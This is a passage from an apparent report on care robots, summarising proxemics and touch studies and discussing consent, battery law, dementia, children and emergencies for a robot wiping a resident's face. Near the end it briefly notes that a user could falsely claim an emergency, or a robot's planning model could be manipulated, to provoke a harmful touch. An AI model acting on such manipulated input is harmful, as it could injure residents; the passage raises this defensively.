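The sponge has a danger score of 7.4, so the formulas give a distance of 16 centimetres and a speed of 73 centimetres per second. The knife scores 70.8, which gives 25 centimetres and 66 centimetres per second. People therefore wanted the knife only 9 centimetres farther away and 9% slower. They also kept an empty gripper slightly farther away than the harmless objects, and several said it "looks a bit like it's going to choke you." A care robot might do better to approach already holding the cloth.

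These preferences reflect comfort and are a poor guide to safety. Under the industrial force limit, the 12-kilogram arm described earlier could approach a face at no more than 0.13 metres per second, and people chose a speed more than five times that for the sponge. The participants stood facing an arm that always followed the same path, and they had set its speed themselves.

Other experiments on speed gave different results. In an assembly task that Oechsner and colleagues review, people preferred a robot that approached at 34 centimetres per second to one at 18 or 51. In a study of robots driving past, participants preferred 80 centimetres per second, except at the closest distance of 60 centimetres, where they preferred the slowest speed. Very slow robots also made people uncomfortable, apparently because of the wait. In some virtual reality experiments, people let a robot come closer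 if it moved slowly, but Oechsner and colleagues found no such trade-off. Their participants wanted a knife to move more slowly and stay farther away.

### Gaze, direction and the part of the body

A robot's gaze can increase or decrease the distance people keep from it, depending on who it is looking at. *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction* (Takayama and Pantofaru, 2009) tested 30 people, some of whom had experience with robots. The participants approached a robot, and the robot also approached them, either on its own or under remote control. When its head pointed at their faces instead of their legs, women wanted more distance and men accepted less. People who had experience with robots or pets kept less distance. Those who had negative attitudes towards robots or tended to worry kept more distance when the robot approached them.

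In *Human-robot proxemics*, Mumm and Mutlu (2011) varied where a humanoid robot called Wakamaru looked and how likeable it was. People who disliked the robot moved farther away when it looked at them, but people who liked it kept the same distance either way. A developer therefore can't assume that eye contact changes the distance everyone keeps by the same amount. A robot that looks at residents to show it has noticed them could reassure some and make others move away.

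The evidence on direction also conflicts. Lauckner and colleagues describe a common assumption that personal space is an ellipse, larger in front of the person than behind. Consistent with this, Walters and colleagues found that people accepted a robot slightly closer from the side (55 centimetres) than from the front (58 centimetres). But *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* found that people were less comfortable when a robot passed behind them than in front, especially if it was humanoid. One explanation is that a frontal approach feels confrontational when the robot is coming to interact, while a robot that is only passing is more worrying when the person can't see it.

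All these distances treat the person as a single point, but people guard some parts of the body more than others. In *SRL Proxemics* (Zhou, Takashita and colleagues, 2026), 18 people wore a pair of robot arms on their backs while a hidden operator controlled the arms. Seventeen wanted the arms to stay about an arm's length from their head and face. Fifteen accepted near-contact around their hands and forearms, and many let the arms come within about a hand's width of the torso if the movement was brief and expected.

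Wiping the face therefore brings a robot into the area where people tolerate it least. But 15 of the 18 participants said that predictability and control affected how they felt about movements near the head. One would accept an arm there for a handover because "I'm expecting it and I can stop it." Participants preferred an arm that paused at the edge of a sensitive area and then came in on a curve. They particularly disliked a hand that suddenly came straight up towards the face, which is how a robot might reach for the chin of someone in a low chair.

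Zhou and colleagues also measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is a sign of arousal. During an approach, the median response was 0.85 on a standardised scale when the robot arms followed a fixed routine, but 0.25 when they followed rules the participants had written. Handovers and withdrawals showed no such difference. All the participants were used to technology, and most were young, so care-home residents could react more strongly.

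### Detecting discomfort from the eyes

Since people differ so much, a robot could try to detect discomfort as it happens. Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *SensHRPS*, had 19 people wear eye-tracking glasses while they chatted with Ameca, a humanoid 187 centimetres tall. Each person had four three-minute conversations, the first at 2 metres and the others at 1.5, 1 and 0.5 metres. Average comfort fell only from 8.32 to 7.64 out of 10. Because everyone started at the farthest distance, some may have grown used to the robot as it got closer.

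The best model tested on the eye data correctly classified conversations as comfortable or uncomfortable 67% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of comfortable conversations it found with how often it was right when it labeled a conversation comfortable, was 0.73 out of 1. A person's minimum pupil diameter was the most useful measurement.

A model that is wrong about one time in three is too unreliable to use alone for judging whether a resident is calm. The cause of a wide pupil is also hard to identify. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, volunteers had wider pupils in a narrow room than in a wide one, although they stopped the robot at about the same distance in both. Light changes pupil size too, so both experiments kept the lighting constant, but it would vary in a care home. When a resident can tell the robot to stop, that is a clearer signal than her pupil size.

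### Turning a distance into a cost

Navigation software often gives every possible path a penalty and chooses the path with the lowest one. *Socially Acceptable Behaviour for Robots Approaching Humans using an Adaptable Personal Space*, by Jeppesen, Bodenhagen and Krüger, describes a planner of this kind that Kirby and colleagues published in 2009. Its penalties took into account personal space, the length of the path, the distance to obstacles and whether the robot passed people on the right.

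Programmers often represent personal space as a Gaussian, a smooth hill that is highest where the person is and falls away with distance. An asymmetric Gaussian falls away at different rates in different directions:

C(x, y) = exp(−½ [(x/σₓ)² + (y/σᵧ)²])

Here x is the robot's distance in front of the person in metres, or behind if x is negative, and y is its distance to the side. The two σ values set how quickly the cost falls. Gao and colleagues illustrate the shape with a front-to-side-to-rear ratio of 1 : 0.67 : 0.5, which holds, for example, if σₓ is 0.9 metres in front of the person and 0.45 metres behind, and σᵧ is 0.6 metres. They measured only the frontal distance and took the ratio from an earlier model.

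The planner then adds up C along the path, multiplies the result by a weight w and adds the path's length L:

total cost = L + w ∫ C ds

Suppose a robot carrying plates has to get past a resident in a dining room. It can take a straight 4-metre path in front of her or a 5-metre path behind her chair. Both come within 0.9 metres of her, and the extra metre of the longer path is too far away to matter to her. With w set to 2, one metre travelled at the top of the hill counts the same as two metres of detour.

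| | In front of her | Behind her |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the path L | 4.00 m | 5.00 m |
| C at the closest point | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| C added up along the path | 0.91 m | 0.20 m |
| Total cost with w = 2 | 5.82 | 5.41 |

The planner sends the robot behind her. If *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* is right about passing robots, she would like this path less than one in front of her. Swapping the front and rear values of σₓ reverses the decision, with a total cost of 4.41 in front and 6.82 behind. The formula can use either shape, so the quality of the decision depends on which shape is correct, and experiments currently disagree about that.

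The weight w matters as much as the shape. With the original values, the robot goes behind the resident only if w is above about 1.4. The weight sets how many metres of detour her comfort is worth, which none of the stop-distance experiments measures. A cost of this kind also never rules out a path completely. If the detour were 2 metres longer than the direct path, the robot would cut in front of her. A developer who wants the robot always to keep a minimum distance has to add that as a separate limit.

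To wipe the resident's face, the robot must go almost to the top of the hill, where a planner that avoids personal space would never send it. Jeppesen and colleagues had a similar problem with a robot that delivers drinks, so they subtracted a smaller hill around the person's outstretched hand, which leaves a gap where the robot may come close. A planner for the wipe could open a gap in front of the resident's chin once she has agreed and close it when she turns away.

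Jeppesen and colleagues showed simulated robot deliveries to people in an online survey, with 36 to 39 answers per question. Paths planned around personal space seemed somewhat less intrusive, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Viewers also found the robot's intentions less clear on these paths. In one delivery, the robot kept the distance its planner required as it curved around a seated man while facing him. One viewer called it "predatory" and another thought it resembled a waiter.

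### The objection to fixed distances

A cost function assumes that the right distance exists before the robot arrives, but one can object that people work it out as they interact, by glancing, leaning or stepping back. According to Mumm and Mutlu, the competing theories of human distance all treat it as depending on how the other party behaves and how close the two people feel to each other. In one of them, the psychologist Michael Argyle's equilibrium theory, people settle where their wish to approach balances their wish to avoid. Anything that changes either wish, such as a robot starting to stare, changes where they settle.

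The measurements give this objection some support. Oechsner and colleagues found that published distances for robots range from 30 to 173 centimetres, depending on the robot, the task and whether the person was standing. Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues, in *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work*, point out that research has neglected the influence of context. A developer who uses one distance from this literature is also relying on the conditions in which it was measured.

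Even so, a robot needs a default distance when it first meets a person, before it has any reactions to learn from. People have some distance preferences even without much interaction. Participants asked to approach a headless tailor's dummy stopped an average of 55 centimetres away, about the same distance they kept from a person. The average from the trials by Walters and colleagues is therefore a reasonable first guess for a robot like theirs, and the robot can adjust it for its task, its posture and the person's reaction.

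When a robot is unsure how close to come, it is usually better to stay too far away than to come too close, because people tend to read extra distance as respect. But in care work, a robot that holds out a cup 20 centimetres too far away could make a frail resident lean out of her chair and fall.

The objection is convincing against a single fixed radius, but much less so against a default that the robot revises. It also depends on both sides being able to negotiate. A resident in a wheelchair with its brakes on can't step back, and one with advanced dementia may not tell the robot to stop. The default matters most for these residents, because the robot may never get a reaction that would lead it to revise the distance.

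### A narrow corridor and a crowded lift

In a narrow corridor, a fixed personal distance can make passing impossible. In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) tested a 65-centimetre-wide delivery robot in a mock-up of an apartment corridor 1.6 metres wide. When the robot ran close to one wall, it left the person about 80 centimetres. Someone half a metre wide could therefore get no more than about 30 centimetres away from it, well inside Hall's intimate zone. A robot that had to keep 57 centimetres away would have to back out of the corridor or block it.

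The experiment had 42 participants and compared four ways for a robot to pass an oncoming person. The robot kept a constant speed, stopped at 1.2 metres, slowed down at 1.2 metres, or moved from the middle to the left-hand side at 8 metres. Shiba and colleagues based the 1.2 metres partly on the inner edge of Hall's social zone. Participants rated the early move as safer and smoother than the other three, giving it 5.15 out of 7 for safety. They also found it more polite than slowing down or keeping a constant speed, but not reliably more polite than stopping.

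Timing explains much of this. If the person walks at 1.4 metres per second and the robot at 0.4, they close a gap of 8 metres in about 4.4 seconds, but a gap of 1.2 metres in only 0.7. The robot needs nearly 2 seconds to move aside at its top sideways speed, so it can't get out of the way in time if it starts at 1.2 metres. The early move also gave the person more room, because it put the robot 20 centimetres closer to the wall than the alternatives did. The experiment can't show how much of the preference came from this extra room.

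The corridor study supports the objection in one respect, since people were reassured by a sign that the robot had noticed them and would give way. But the developers could set a default distance of 8 metres for giving that sign. In a pilot with ten people, 6 metres felt uncomfortably close and some found 10 metres confusing. The default has limits at blind corners, where the robot couldn't see people early enough and none of the four behaviours was clearly better. The side the robot should keep to also depends on the country, and this one kept left because people in Japan do.

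The cost function, like fixed distances, works poorly in a crowded lift. If a robot stands between two residents, with one 0.6 metres to each side, each adds 0.61 to the cost. A planner that sums them gets 1.21, which is higher than the cost of 1 for standing exactly where a lone person is. Counting only the nearest person avoids this problem, but then the planner treats a packed lift like one with a single passenger.

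People accept much smaller distances in a lift than in a dining room. Jeppesen and colleagues note that people willingly give up some personal space when they enter certain places, and that they can't always keep it on public transport. This acceptance depends on who enters first, because a resident who steps in beside a robot has chosen to stand near it. If the robot squeezes in beside her, she hasn't chosen to be that close and can't leave until the doors open again.

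A sensible default is for the robot to wait for the next lift unless the people inside invite it in. If residents join it in the lift, it could keep its arms down, stand still and point its head away from their faces. The experiments on posture and gaze partly support this, although their volunteers had more room and could end the approach. Waiting is a problem when the robot is carrying something a resident needs urgently, and a nurse may then have to ask people to make room.

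## What a touch means and who may permit it

A resident may be comfortable with a robot beside her chair but still object when it puts a cloth to her chin. She may dislike what the touch seems to mean, or that nobody asked her. Roboticists have run experiments on the meaning of touch for well over a decade, but they have done much less on permission, where the most developed rules come from law.

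### Instrumental and affective touch

Instrumental touch is touch that a task requires, such as cleaning skin or dressing a wound. Affective touch, such as a comforting pat, is meant to express or change a feeling. Roboticists took the distinction from research on nurses. *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of 165 interactions between nurses and patients. Observers saw instrumental touch in 78% of them and affective touch in 42%, so at least 20% included both.

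One way to tell instrumental touch from affectionate touch is to ask whether the task would fail without it. A robot wiping soup off a resident's chin has to press a cloth to it, but doesn't need to rest its other hand on her shoulder unless she is likely to slump forward. The same movement may be either kind of touch, though. If three strokes clean her chin, a fourth identical stroke is no longer instrumental, and she might take it for thoroughness or for a caress.

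The robot's plan states the purpose of a touch, for example as an instruction from the orchestrator to clean the chin, but the resident never sees the plan. She judges the purpose from what the robot says, how it moves and what has just happened. A contact norm about purpose therefore has to cover what the robot tells her as well as what it plans. Otherwise the norm would allow a robot to say it is cleaning her cheek when it plans to calm her down.

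Even between people, touching the face can be unwelcome. Chen and colleagues cite another study, in which older people in hospice care were uncomfortable when nurses touched their faces. The patients described only instrumental touches on the arm or shoulder as comfortable.

### The robot nurse experiment

In an experiment first reported in 2011, Chen and colleagues tested whether the stated purpose of a robot's touch changes how people react to it. The 56 participants, students aged 18 to 29 and mostly engineers, lay one at a time on a bed in a simulated hospital room. The researchers told them that a robot nurse would mimic nursing tasks with gestures, but didn't tell them it would touch them.

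The robot, Cody, lowered a flat hand covered with towelling onto the participant's forearm, moved it 14 centimetres one way and back at about 4 centimetres per second, and lifted it. The average force was 2.4 newtons, far below the 9 newtons at which the most sensitive Mainz volunteers felt pain in the cheek. The arm was also so soft that, with a target one centimetre beneath the skin, it would have pushed with less than 0.6 newtons, compared with 5 to 20 newtons for the stiffer arms in the earlier example.

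Only the robot's speech varied. The robot told half the participants that it was cleaning them, and told the other half, "Everything will be all right, you are doing well." In each half, 14 people heard the robot speak before the touch and 14 heard it afterwards.

The stated purpose made a large difference to how people judged the touch. Ten of the 28 people who heard the reassurance agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch their arm, but only one of the 28 who heard about cleaning did. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the cleaning touch 4.8 for necessity and the comforting touch 2.9. They also tended to enjoy the cleaning touch more, though the evidence for this was weaker.

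These results may understate how much a distressed patient would welcome comfort, because the participants were healthy and didn't need comforting. The cleaning was also a pretence, since their arms weren't dirty. The researchers excluded six of their 63 recruits for misunderstanding the robot's purpose. In a care home, where hearing loss and dementia are common, a larger share of the people the robot touched would probably misunderstand its purpose.

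The spoken warning had the opposite effect to the one Chen and colleagues expected. People who heard the robot speak first felt more aroused, meaning alert or agitated, reported fewer positive feelings, and wished more strongly that the robot had not touched them. Only the arousal result remained significant after correcting for the number of measures.

The voice itself may have been the problem, since one participant called it "thundering". Skin conductance readings also suggest that the robot's reach worked as a warning. On a scale from each person's lowest reading to their highest, arousal rose by 0.26 when speech came first and by 0.33 when the reach came first. The second of the two added little, but the contact raised arousal in every group.

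The experiment is weak evidence against announcing a touch. The reassuring sentence did not mention touching, so half of the participants counted as warned were not told that the robot would touch their arm. Fifteen participants said afterwards that they would have liked a warning, and 11 of them had not had one. Cody also never asked anyone for permission, which is different from warning them. For the face wipe, quietly asking a resident who has already noticed the robot is a better guess than staying silent or suddenly speaking loudly.

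Charles Kemp, a member of the Georgia Tech team, said that making robots safe and effective is "not going to be enough" if people misread their intentions (Georgia Tech, 2011).

### Whether robots should comfort people by touch

People who watch a robot touch someone else also prefer instrumental touch. Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022), in *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, showed 163 people videos of a robot with a young male patient. Viewers who saw contact rated its appropriateness 7.32 out of 9 when the robot held his wrist to take his temperature, and 4.50 when it patted his arm to comfort him. The two movements differed, so this experiment, unlike the one with Cody, can't isolate the effect of purpose.

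A practical purpose does not make every touch acceptable, however. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), a survey that compared caregivers' views across several languages, respondents rated robots that help patients into bed less favourably than three other types of care robot. Worries about accidents and loss of control sometimes seemed to outweigh the benefits. A patient being lifted depends completely on the robot and cannot turn away, as a resident usually can when a robot wipes her chin.

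The case for comforting touch is that it can do people good. *A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis* (Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) combined 137 studies that compared touch with no touch. Touch from a human improved adults' mental health by 0.58 standard deviations relative to no touch, and touch from an object or robot improved it by 0.34. For physical health, the benefits were about equal, at 0.51 and 0.56. The analysis groups robots with other objects, so it doesn't show the effect of robots alone.

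Hugging robots show what affective touch that people want might look like. Block, Christen and colleagues built HuggieBot 2.0, a padded, heated robot about the size of an adult, and described it in *The Six Hug Commandments* (2021). When a person walked towards it, the robot asked, "Can I have a hug, please?" It closed its arms until they met resistance, and in some hugs it let go when the person did.

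Thirty-two people each tried eight versions of the hug. They enjoyed it significantly more when the robot adjusted to their size. Seventeen said they preferred the robot to let go when they did, instead of after a set time of one second, although their numerical ratings showed no significant difference. By the end of the session, participants trusted the robot more and felt better understood by it.

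Block and colleagues' participants had all signed up for a study about hugging a robot, and the paper points out that nobody refused a hug, though someone might in ordinary life. The results therefore apply to people who want to be hugged. Cody's participants had not expected any touch, which may partly explain why so many disliked being comforted. This evidence supports having a care robot offer comforting touch only to residents who ask for it.

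Onlookers' approval of a touch is a poor substitute for asking the resident. Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Observing Robot Touch in Context*, had 332 people watch a video in which someone's computer screen went black. A robot said either "That's OK, I know how to fix this" or "What did you do?" In half the versions, it also touched the person gently on the back without warning.

Viewers generally rated the robot higher when it touched the person, even when it was scolding them. For example, they found it fairer and wanted it more as a teammate. When the person was a man, viewers were more confident in the robot's skills with the touch than without it (3.92 versus 3.28 out of 5), but they were slightly less confident with the touch when the person was a woman (3.69 versus 3.79).

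A company that tested its care robot on visiting relatives could conclude that it should touch residents more often, without asking any residents. Arnold and Scheutz used video partly because consent makes touch difficult to study in a laboratory. Researchers who announce a touch beforehand, or have participants touch the robot first, change the reaction they want to measure.

### The last 20 centimetres

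Comfortable distances for a whole robot don't indicate where its hand should pause on the way to a face. Shiomi, Shatani and Minato (2018) used the stop-distance task to measure the comfortable distance between one person's hand and another's face. In each of 40 pairs of young adults, one person slowly reached towards the other's face. Across 11,699 reaches, the average distance between hand and face was 20 centimetres, with a standard deviation between people of 8.5 centimetres.

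If these distances follow a bell curve, a hand that stops at 30 centimetres is still too close for about one person in eight. The angle of approach and the genders of the two people made no significant difference. Repetition had little effect, with the average falling from 21.3 centimetres in the first ten reaches to 19.3 in the last ten.

A robot could use 30 centimetres as a first guess for where to pause with the cloth, but only as a lower bound. No robot hand approached anyone's face in this experiment, and most of the people who wore robot arms in the study by Zhou and colleagues wanted them about an arm's length from the head. The robot should ask for permission before it gets this close, and the pause then gives the resident a last chance to change her mind.

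At that point, the robot could also show her where it is about to touch. *Mirror Skin* (Wagmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot skin that works as a display. Before the robot touches someone's shoulder, its hand shows a live picture of that shoulder, with a small portrait indicating whether the robot or the person should make contact. In virtual reality, 12 people understood the display faster and more accurately than a robot's gestures and gaze. A resident would see her own chin on the robot's palm, which is clear if her eyesight is good but may confuse someone with dementia.

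Another solution is to let the person make the contact. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), a robot accompanied 24 people aged 68 to 88 along a ten-metre path. In three of four conditions, it offered its arm, asked the person to take it in a particular way, and waited until they did. Participants felt safer and more comfortable when they held its wrist or rested a forearm on its arm than when they walked beside it without contact. Physiological measurements showed slightly more stress with the robot than before the walk.

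These participants were healthy and an experimenter steered the robot, but the design would transfer easily to the face wipe. The robot could hand the resident the cloth, or hold it still near her chin so she can lean into it. Many residents could then control the pressure and timing themselves, and the robot would need to wipe only the faces of those who can't.

### Permission and offensive contact

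A person permits a touch when she agrees to that touch for that purpose, understands roughly what will happen, and is free to refuse. Her permission lasts until the touch is over or she changes her mind. If she can't make the decision, someone with the authority to decide for her may agree instead, which is called proxy consent.

A touch that is safe and comfortable still needs permission. The neighbour with dementia enjoyed being wiped, but nobody had agreed to it. Dental patients, by contrast, permit treatment that they find unpleasant and that carries some risk. The cost function in the previous section could trade a resident's comfort against a shorter path. Permission shouldn't be another term in that function, because a large enough benefit elsewhere could then outweigh a refusal. It works better as a condition that the robot must meet before it starts.

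The law of battery is a useful test because contact can be battery without causing injury. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, battery is the civil wrong of intentionally making harmful or offensive contact with someone who hasn't consented. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines contact as offensive if it "offends a reasonable sense of personal dignity". Stroking someone's cheek can meet this definition even if it leaves no mark.

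The word "reasonable" keeps the standard from depending on one person's unusual sensitivity or another's good intentions. It also allows for everyday contact. In *Collins v Wilcock* (1984), an English court treated jostling in a crowd or a tap on the shoulder to get attention as generally acceptable. But it held that a police officer had committed battery by taking hold of a woman's arm, without arresting her, to keep her from walking away.

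In the American case *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a patient agreed to surgery on her right ear, but the surgeon found that the left was worse and operated on that one. The court held that this could be battery, even though the surgeon had operated skilfully. Similarly, a robot with permission to wipe a resident's chin would exceed that permission by cleaning the resident's ears, even if they needed it.

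In *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel* (1967), a manager snatched a plate from a Black guest's hand and shouted that he could not be served. The court held that this was battery even though the manager never touched the guest's body. A contact norm should therefore also cover what residents hold, wear or sit in. A resident has good reason to be offended if a robot pushes her wheelchair out of its way without asking, even if it doesn't touch her skin.

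Battery law is harder to apply to the robot itself, because it requires intent and nobody can sue a robot. A nurse who sends a robot to wipe a resident's face intends the contact, much as if she used her own hand. If the robot pats the resident's cheek without instruction, a claim for negligence or a defective product may fit better. Developers can still borrow the test by asking whether a reasonable person would object to a touch even if it caused no pain or injury.

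### Getting permission before the first move

Meng and Cruz (2026), in *Initiation Safety*, argue that robots need a separate check, called initiation authorization, before the first social action that is hard to undo, such as a greeting, a grasp or a step into someone's space. A collision detector checks whether a movement is physically safe, and other software may check a plan the robot has already made, but neither determines whether the robot should begin.

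According to Meng and Cruz, many robots speak once a score estimating how receptive someone seems passes a threshold. In their alternative, probe–authorize–speak, the robot starts with small movements it can easily take back and watches how the person responds. The table shows the four levels of this approach, with a possible adaptation to the face wipe that is not part of their proposal.

| Level | What the person must show | What the robot does | Possible version for the face wipe |
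|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Someone is nearby | Stays still | Stands back with its arms down |
| 1 | Brief eye contact | Turns its head to the person | Greets the resident and shows her the cloth |
| 2 | Sustained attention without walking away | Turns its body to the person | Asks whether it may wipe her chin |
| 3 | Stays nearby for several seconds | Keeps facing the person | Waits for a yes, then slowly raises the cloth |

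Ten times a second, the software checks whether the robot may speak. It allows the first word only if two conditions hold:

e ≥ τ(ρ) and level ≥ 2

Here e is the current engagement score, which combines gaze, speech, approach and how long the person stays. The operator sets ρ to control how bold or cautious the robot should be in a particular place, and τ(ρ) is the resulting threshold. The robot also records how far the score was above the threshold when it spoke, so that an operator can review the decision later.

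Meng and Cruz implemented this on a humanoid robot at a doorway, where it controlled only speech. They replayed one recorded encounter under two policies. A robot with a simple threshold would have spoken after about 3 seconds, whereas theirs waited about 10. The replay confirms that the check delays the first word, but it can't show whether people prefer the delay, because a recorded person doesn't react to a robot turning its head.

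Meng and Cruz plan a user study to compare their method with a simple threshold and with a more cautious setting. They also want to extend the method to groups of people and connect it to VLAs, so that it controls reaching and approaching as well as speech. Nobody has yet tested initiation authorization on touch.

The method also infers willingness from attention, although Meng and Cruz warn that looking at a robot isn't the same as wanting it to say hello. That inference is tolerable when the robot only asks "May I help?", because a person can ignore the offer, but it is much too weak to justify touch. A resident in a wheelchair with its brakes on will meet the "stays nearby for several seconds" criterion even if she dislikes the robot, and she may stare at it because it frightens her. Before wiping her face, the robot needs a yes in words or a clear equivalent, such as a nod or lifting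 her chin towards the cloth.

Foundation models could help interpret such signs. *Agreeing to Interact in Human-Robot Interaction using Large Language Models* (Sasabuchi, Wake and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Phi-3 Vision on 84 situations in which a robot had to decide whether to speak, wait or attract someone's attention. The models coped when the right action was clear, but had trouble when they had to balance the person's situation against the robot's. In early tests, vision-language models were also poor at judging whether a person was facing the robot, so the researchers added a separate face detector. Current models are much stronger and may no longer have these weaknesses.

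### How people judge unrequested approaches

Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Robots Intervene?*, measured what happens when a robot offers unrequested help. In a simulated hospital storeroom, 32 people who did not work in hospitals prepared a tray of food, fluids and pills for a patient. They did the task twice, once with the robot following them around and offering help whenever they turned or moved without speaking. The other time, it usually kept its distance and came only when they asked or when the situation suggested they needed help.

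Participants rated the persistent robot 2.88 out of 5 for intrusiveness and the restrained one 1.91. Most found the robot's closeness unnecessary and invasive, and some described its unrequested approaches as intrusive. Hriscu and colleagues conclude that robots should take permission into account when they move towards people.

Even so, 14 people preferred the persistent robot, 15 preferred the restrained one and 3 had no preference. Those who liked the persistent robot acknowledged that it intruded more but said it was better company in an unfamiliar place. Some people felt less supported and more isolated with the restrained robot. A developer who asked only which robot people preferred would have missed the difference in intrusiveness.

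No robot touched anyone in this experiment, and an unrequested touch would probably bother people more than an unrequested offer of help. Lonely residents might still welcome a robot that often comes over to talk. A care home could let each resident choose how readily the robot approaches her, but require the robot to ask before every touch.

### When consent is withdrawn

Suppose the resident agrees to have her face wiped and then turns her head away halfway through. A rule must specify which signs count as withdrawing consent, how quickly the robot must respond and what happens to the unfinished job. She may only have turned to look at the television, but stopping unnecessarily means just a few seconds' delay and another question, which is better than wiping the face of someone who is trying to get away. The robot should therefore treat turning away, pushing its arm or saying anything like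 "no" as a reason to stop.

Stopping a robot's touch must not take strength. HuggieBot 2.0 released people if they let go of its back or pushed against its arms hard enough to produce a torque of 20 newton-metres at a joint. Half a metre from the joint, this takes a push of 40 newtons. The volunteers, aged 21 to 60, could push that hard, but a frail resident might not be able to. Letting go takes almost no effort, and a robot holding a cloth needs a stop signal that is just as easy to give.

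Stopping can also mean different things. If the robot freezes with the cloth over the resident's mouth, it has stopped wiping but is still touching her. It should lift the cloth and move its hand back beyond the distance at which it paused. If it is lifting her out of bed when she objects, it has to lower her to the nearest safe place rather than let go. The rule needs to define, before each task starts, how the robot can safely end contact.

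It must also settle how long a yes lasts and how often the robot may ask again after a no. All 56 of Cody's participants let it touch them a second time, but their average score for positive feelings fell from 27.6 to 22.9 on a scale from 10 to 50. Accepting a repeated touch is therefore poor evidence that a person is still happy with it. Asking before each wipe takes only a moment. After a refusal, the robot could ask once more later and then leave the matter to a nurse, since repeated requests can wear people down until they agree.

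### A resident with dementia

A resident with dementia may answer yes without understanding the question, or agree and forget a moment later why the robot is there. A rule must specify who judges whether she can consent, who may consent for her and what happens if she resists.

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires carers to presume that an adult can make her own decisions and to assess her ability to make each one separately. A woman who can't manage her money may still be able to refuse a face wipe. If she can't make that decision, carers may act in her best interests, taking her wishes and feelings into account. Her daughter has no automatic right to consent for her, but may have authority if the woman appointed her as an attorney while she still had the capacity to do so.

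A robot shouldn't make this assessment from a few sentences of conversation. Staff who know the resident can make it and record which touches she or her proxy has approved. The robot should still tell her what it is about to do and look for assent, which is willing cooperation from someone who can't give full consent. If she pulls away, it should stop, even if her proxy has agreed.

If a resident always pulls away, the robot shouldn't insist, but someone should still help her get clean, because food left on the skin can make it sore and embarrass her in front of visitors. A nurse can hum a song, try a different cloth or come back after tea, and can notice that the resident resists because a tooth hurts. This takes staff time that the care home hoped to save, so a developer should leave such residents out when estimating how much work the robot will do.

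Her earlier wishes can also conflict with her present ones. Suppose she wrote, before her illness, that no machine should ever touch her face, but now smiles and leans towards the cloth. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that decisions people made while competent should govern their later care, while the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser gave more weight to the person's present interests. Under a cautious rule, the robot would not touch her face if she had refused at either time, because a human carer can usually wipe it instead. If no carer were available, it would be much less clear which wish to follow.

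### A child

Suppose a resident asks the robot to wipe ice cream off her visiting grandson's face. The robot's rules must specify which adult can give permission and how much the child's answer counts. His grandmother may not be his guardian, and the robot can't tell from a family resemblance whether she is. Unless a parent has agreed, the robot can offer her a cloth and let her do it.

A robot normally needs a parent's permission to touch a young child, but that permission shouldn't be enough if the touch is optional. For example, a child who hides behind a chair is refusing the touch. Older children may also have more say in law. In the *Gillick* case (1985), the House of Lords held that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if they understand it well enough.

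A robot should treat a child's consent with more caution than an adult's. Leven and colleagues describe an experiment in which walking hand in hand with a robot seemed to help children form a relationship with it. A child who thinks of the robot as a friend may agree to a touch to please it. Children may also run up and hug the robot without asking, so the rule has to cover contact that the child starts. It is safer for the robot to keep its arms still and call an adult than to hug back, particularly because the force limits in the standards come from tests on adults.

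### An order to touch someone else

A user can permit touches to his own body, but not to anyone else's. If he tells the robot to pat the woman in the next chair on the head, she is a bystander, and his order does not give the robot permission to touch her. The same applies when a nurse orders a face wipe for a patient or a husband requests one for his wife. The person giving the order may know best what needs doing, but the robot still has to ask the person it will touch, unless the user is that person's proxy for this decision.

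The rule must also specify whether some contacts are so ordinary that the robot needn't ask. Suppose the user says, "Tap him on the shoulder and tell him lunch is ready." Between people, the tap would normally be lawful under *Collins v Wilcock*, but it is unclear whether people or courts would accept the same tap from a robot. The robot can usually avoid the problem by moving into view and speaking. If the man is deaf and facing away, it could wave or flash a light before touching him.

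Some orders would have the robot overpower someone, for example "Hold her still while I give her the pills." A robot should not treat such an order as ordinary care, even from a nurse. Restraining a person requires legal grounds well beyond permission to assist her, and the robot can't check them on the spot. It should decline and call another member of staff.

### An emergency

If a resident starts to fall, the robot has no time to ask whether it may catch her. Many legal systems allow people to give urgent care to someone who can't consent, unless they know that the person has refused it. A rule for robots must specify what counts as an emergency, who can declare one, which touches are allowed and when the exception ends.

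The exception should apply only when serious harm is about to happen and the person cannot answer in time. It never covers soup on a resident's chin, and it covers a fall only while the fall is happening. Once the resident is sitting on the floor and says "Don't touch me," the robot has to listen to her again. It can stay with her, call a nurse and keep others from tripping over her.

Even in an emergency, a robot may lack the skill to touch someone safely. Grabbing a falling woman by the wrist may break it, and pulling her upright afterwards may worsen an injury to her hip or neck. The rule should list the emergency touches for which developers have tested the robot, and require the robot to call for help in all other cases. A list that is too short can also do harm, because the robot will refuse contact that would have helped.

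Urgency may justify interrupting someone without justifying touch. In one example from Sasabuchi and colleagues, a robot has to tell a person who is on the phone about a fire. It should interrupt the call at once, but a loud voice will normally be enough. If the person is asleep and a loud voice doesn't wake her, the case for shaking her shoulder is strong.

If a robot may touch people without their consent in an emergency, a user who wants it to grab someone might simply claim that she is choking. Meng and Cruz make a similar point about robots whose planning model has been manipulated into making a harmful first move. The robot should therefore look for its own evidence of an emergency, such as a person on the floor or a smoke alarm, and alert staff whenever it uses the exception. Because checking could delay help in a real emergency, the robot should require less evidence for touches that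 would do little harm if the claim were false.

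## How norms differ between cultures and persons

A robot that asks before every touch still has to decide how far away to stand while asking, and whether it is normal to offer to wipe someone's face. The right answers vary by country, by relationship and among people in the same country, and each kind of variation calls for a different design. A manufacturer can choose a country setting before delivery, but the robot can only learn how a resident regards it and what she dislikes after it meets her.

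### Preferred distance in 42 countries

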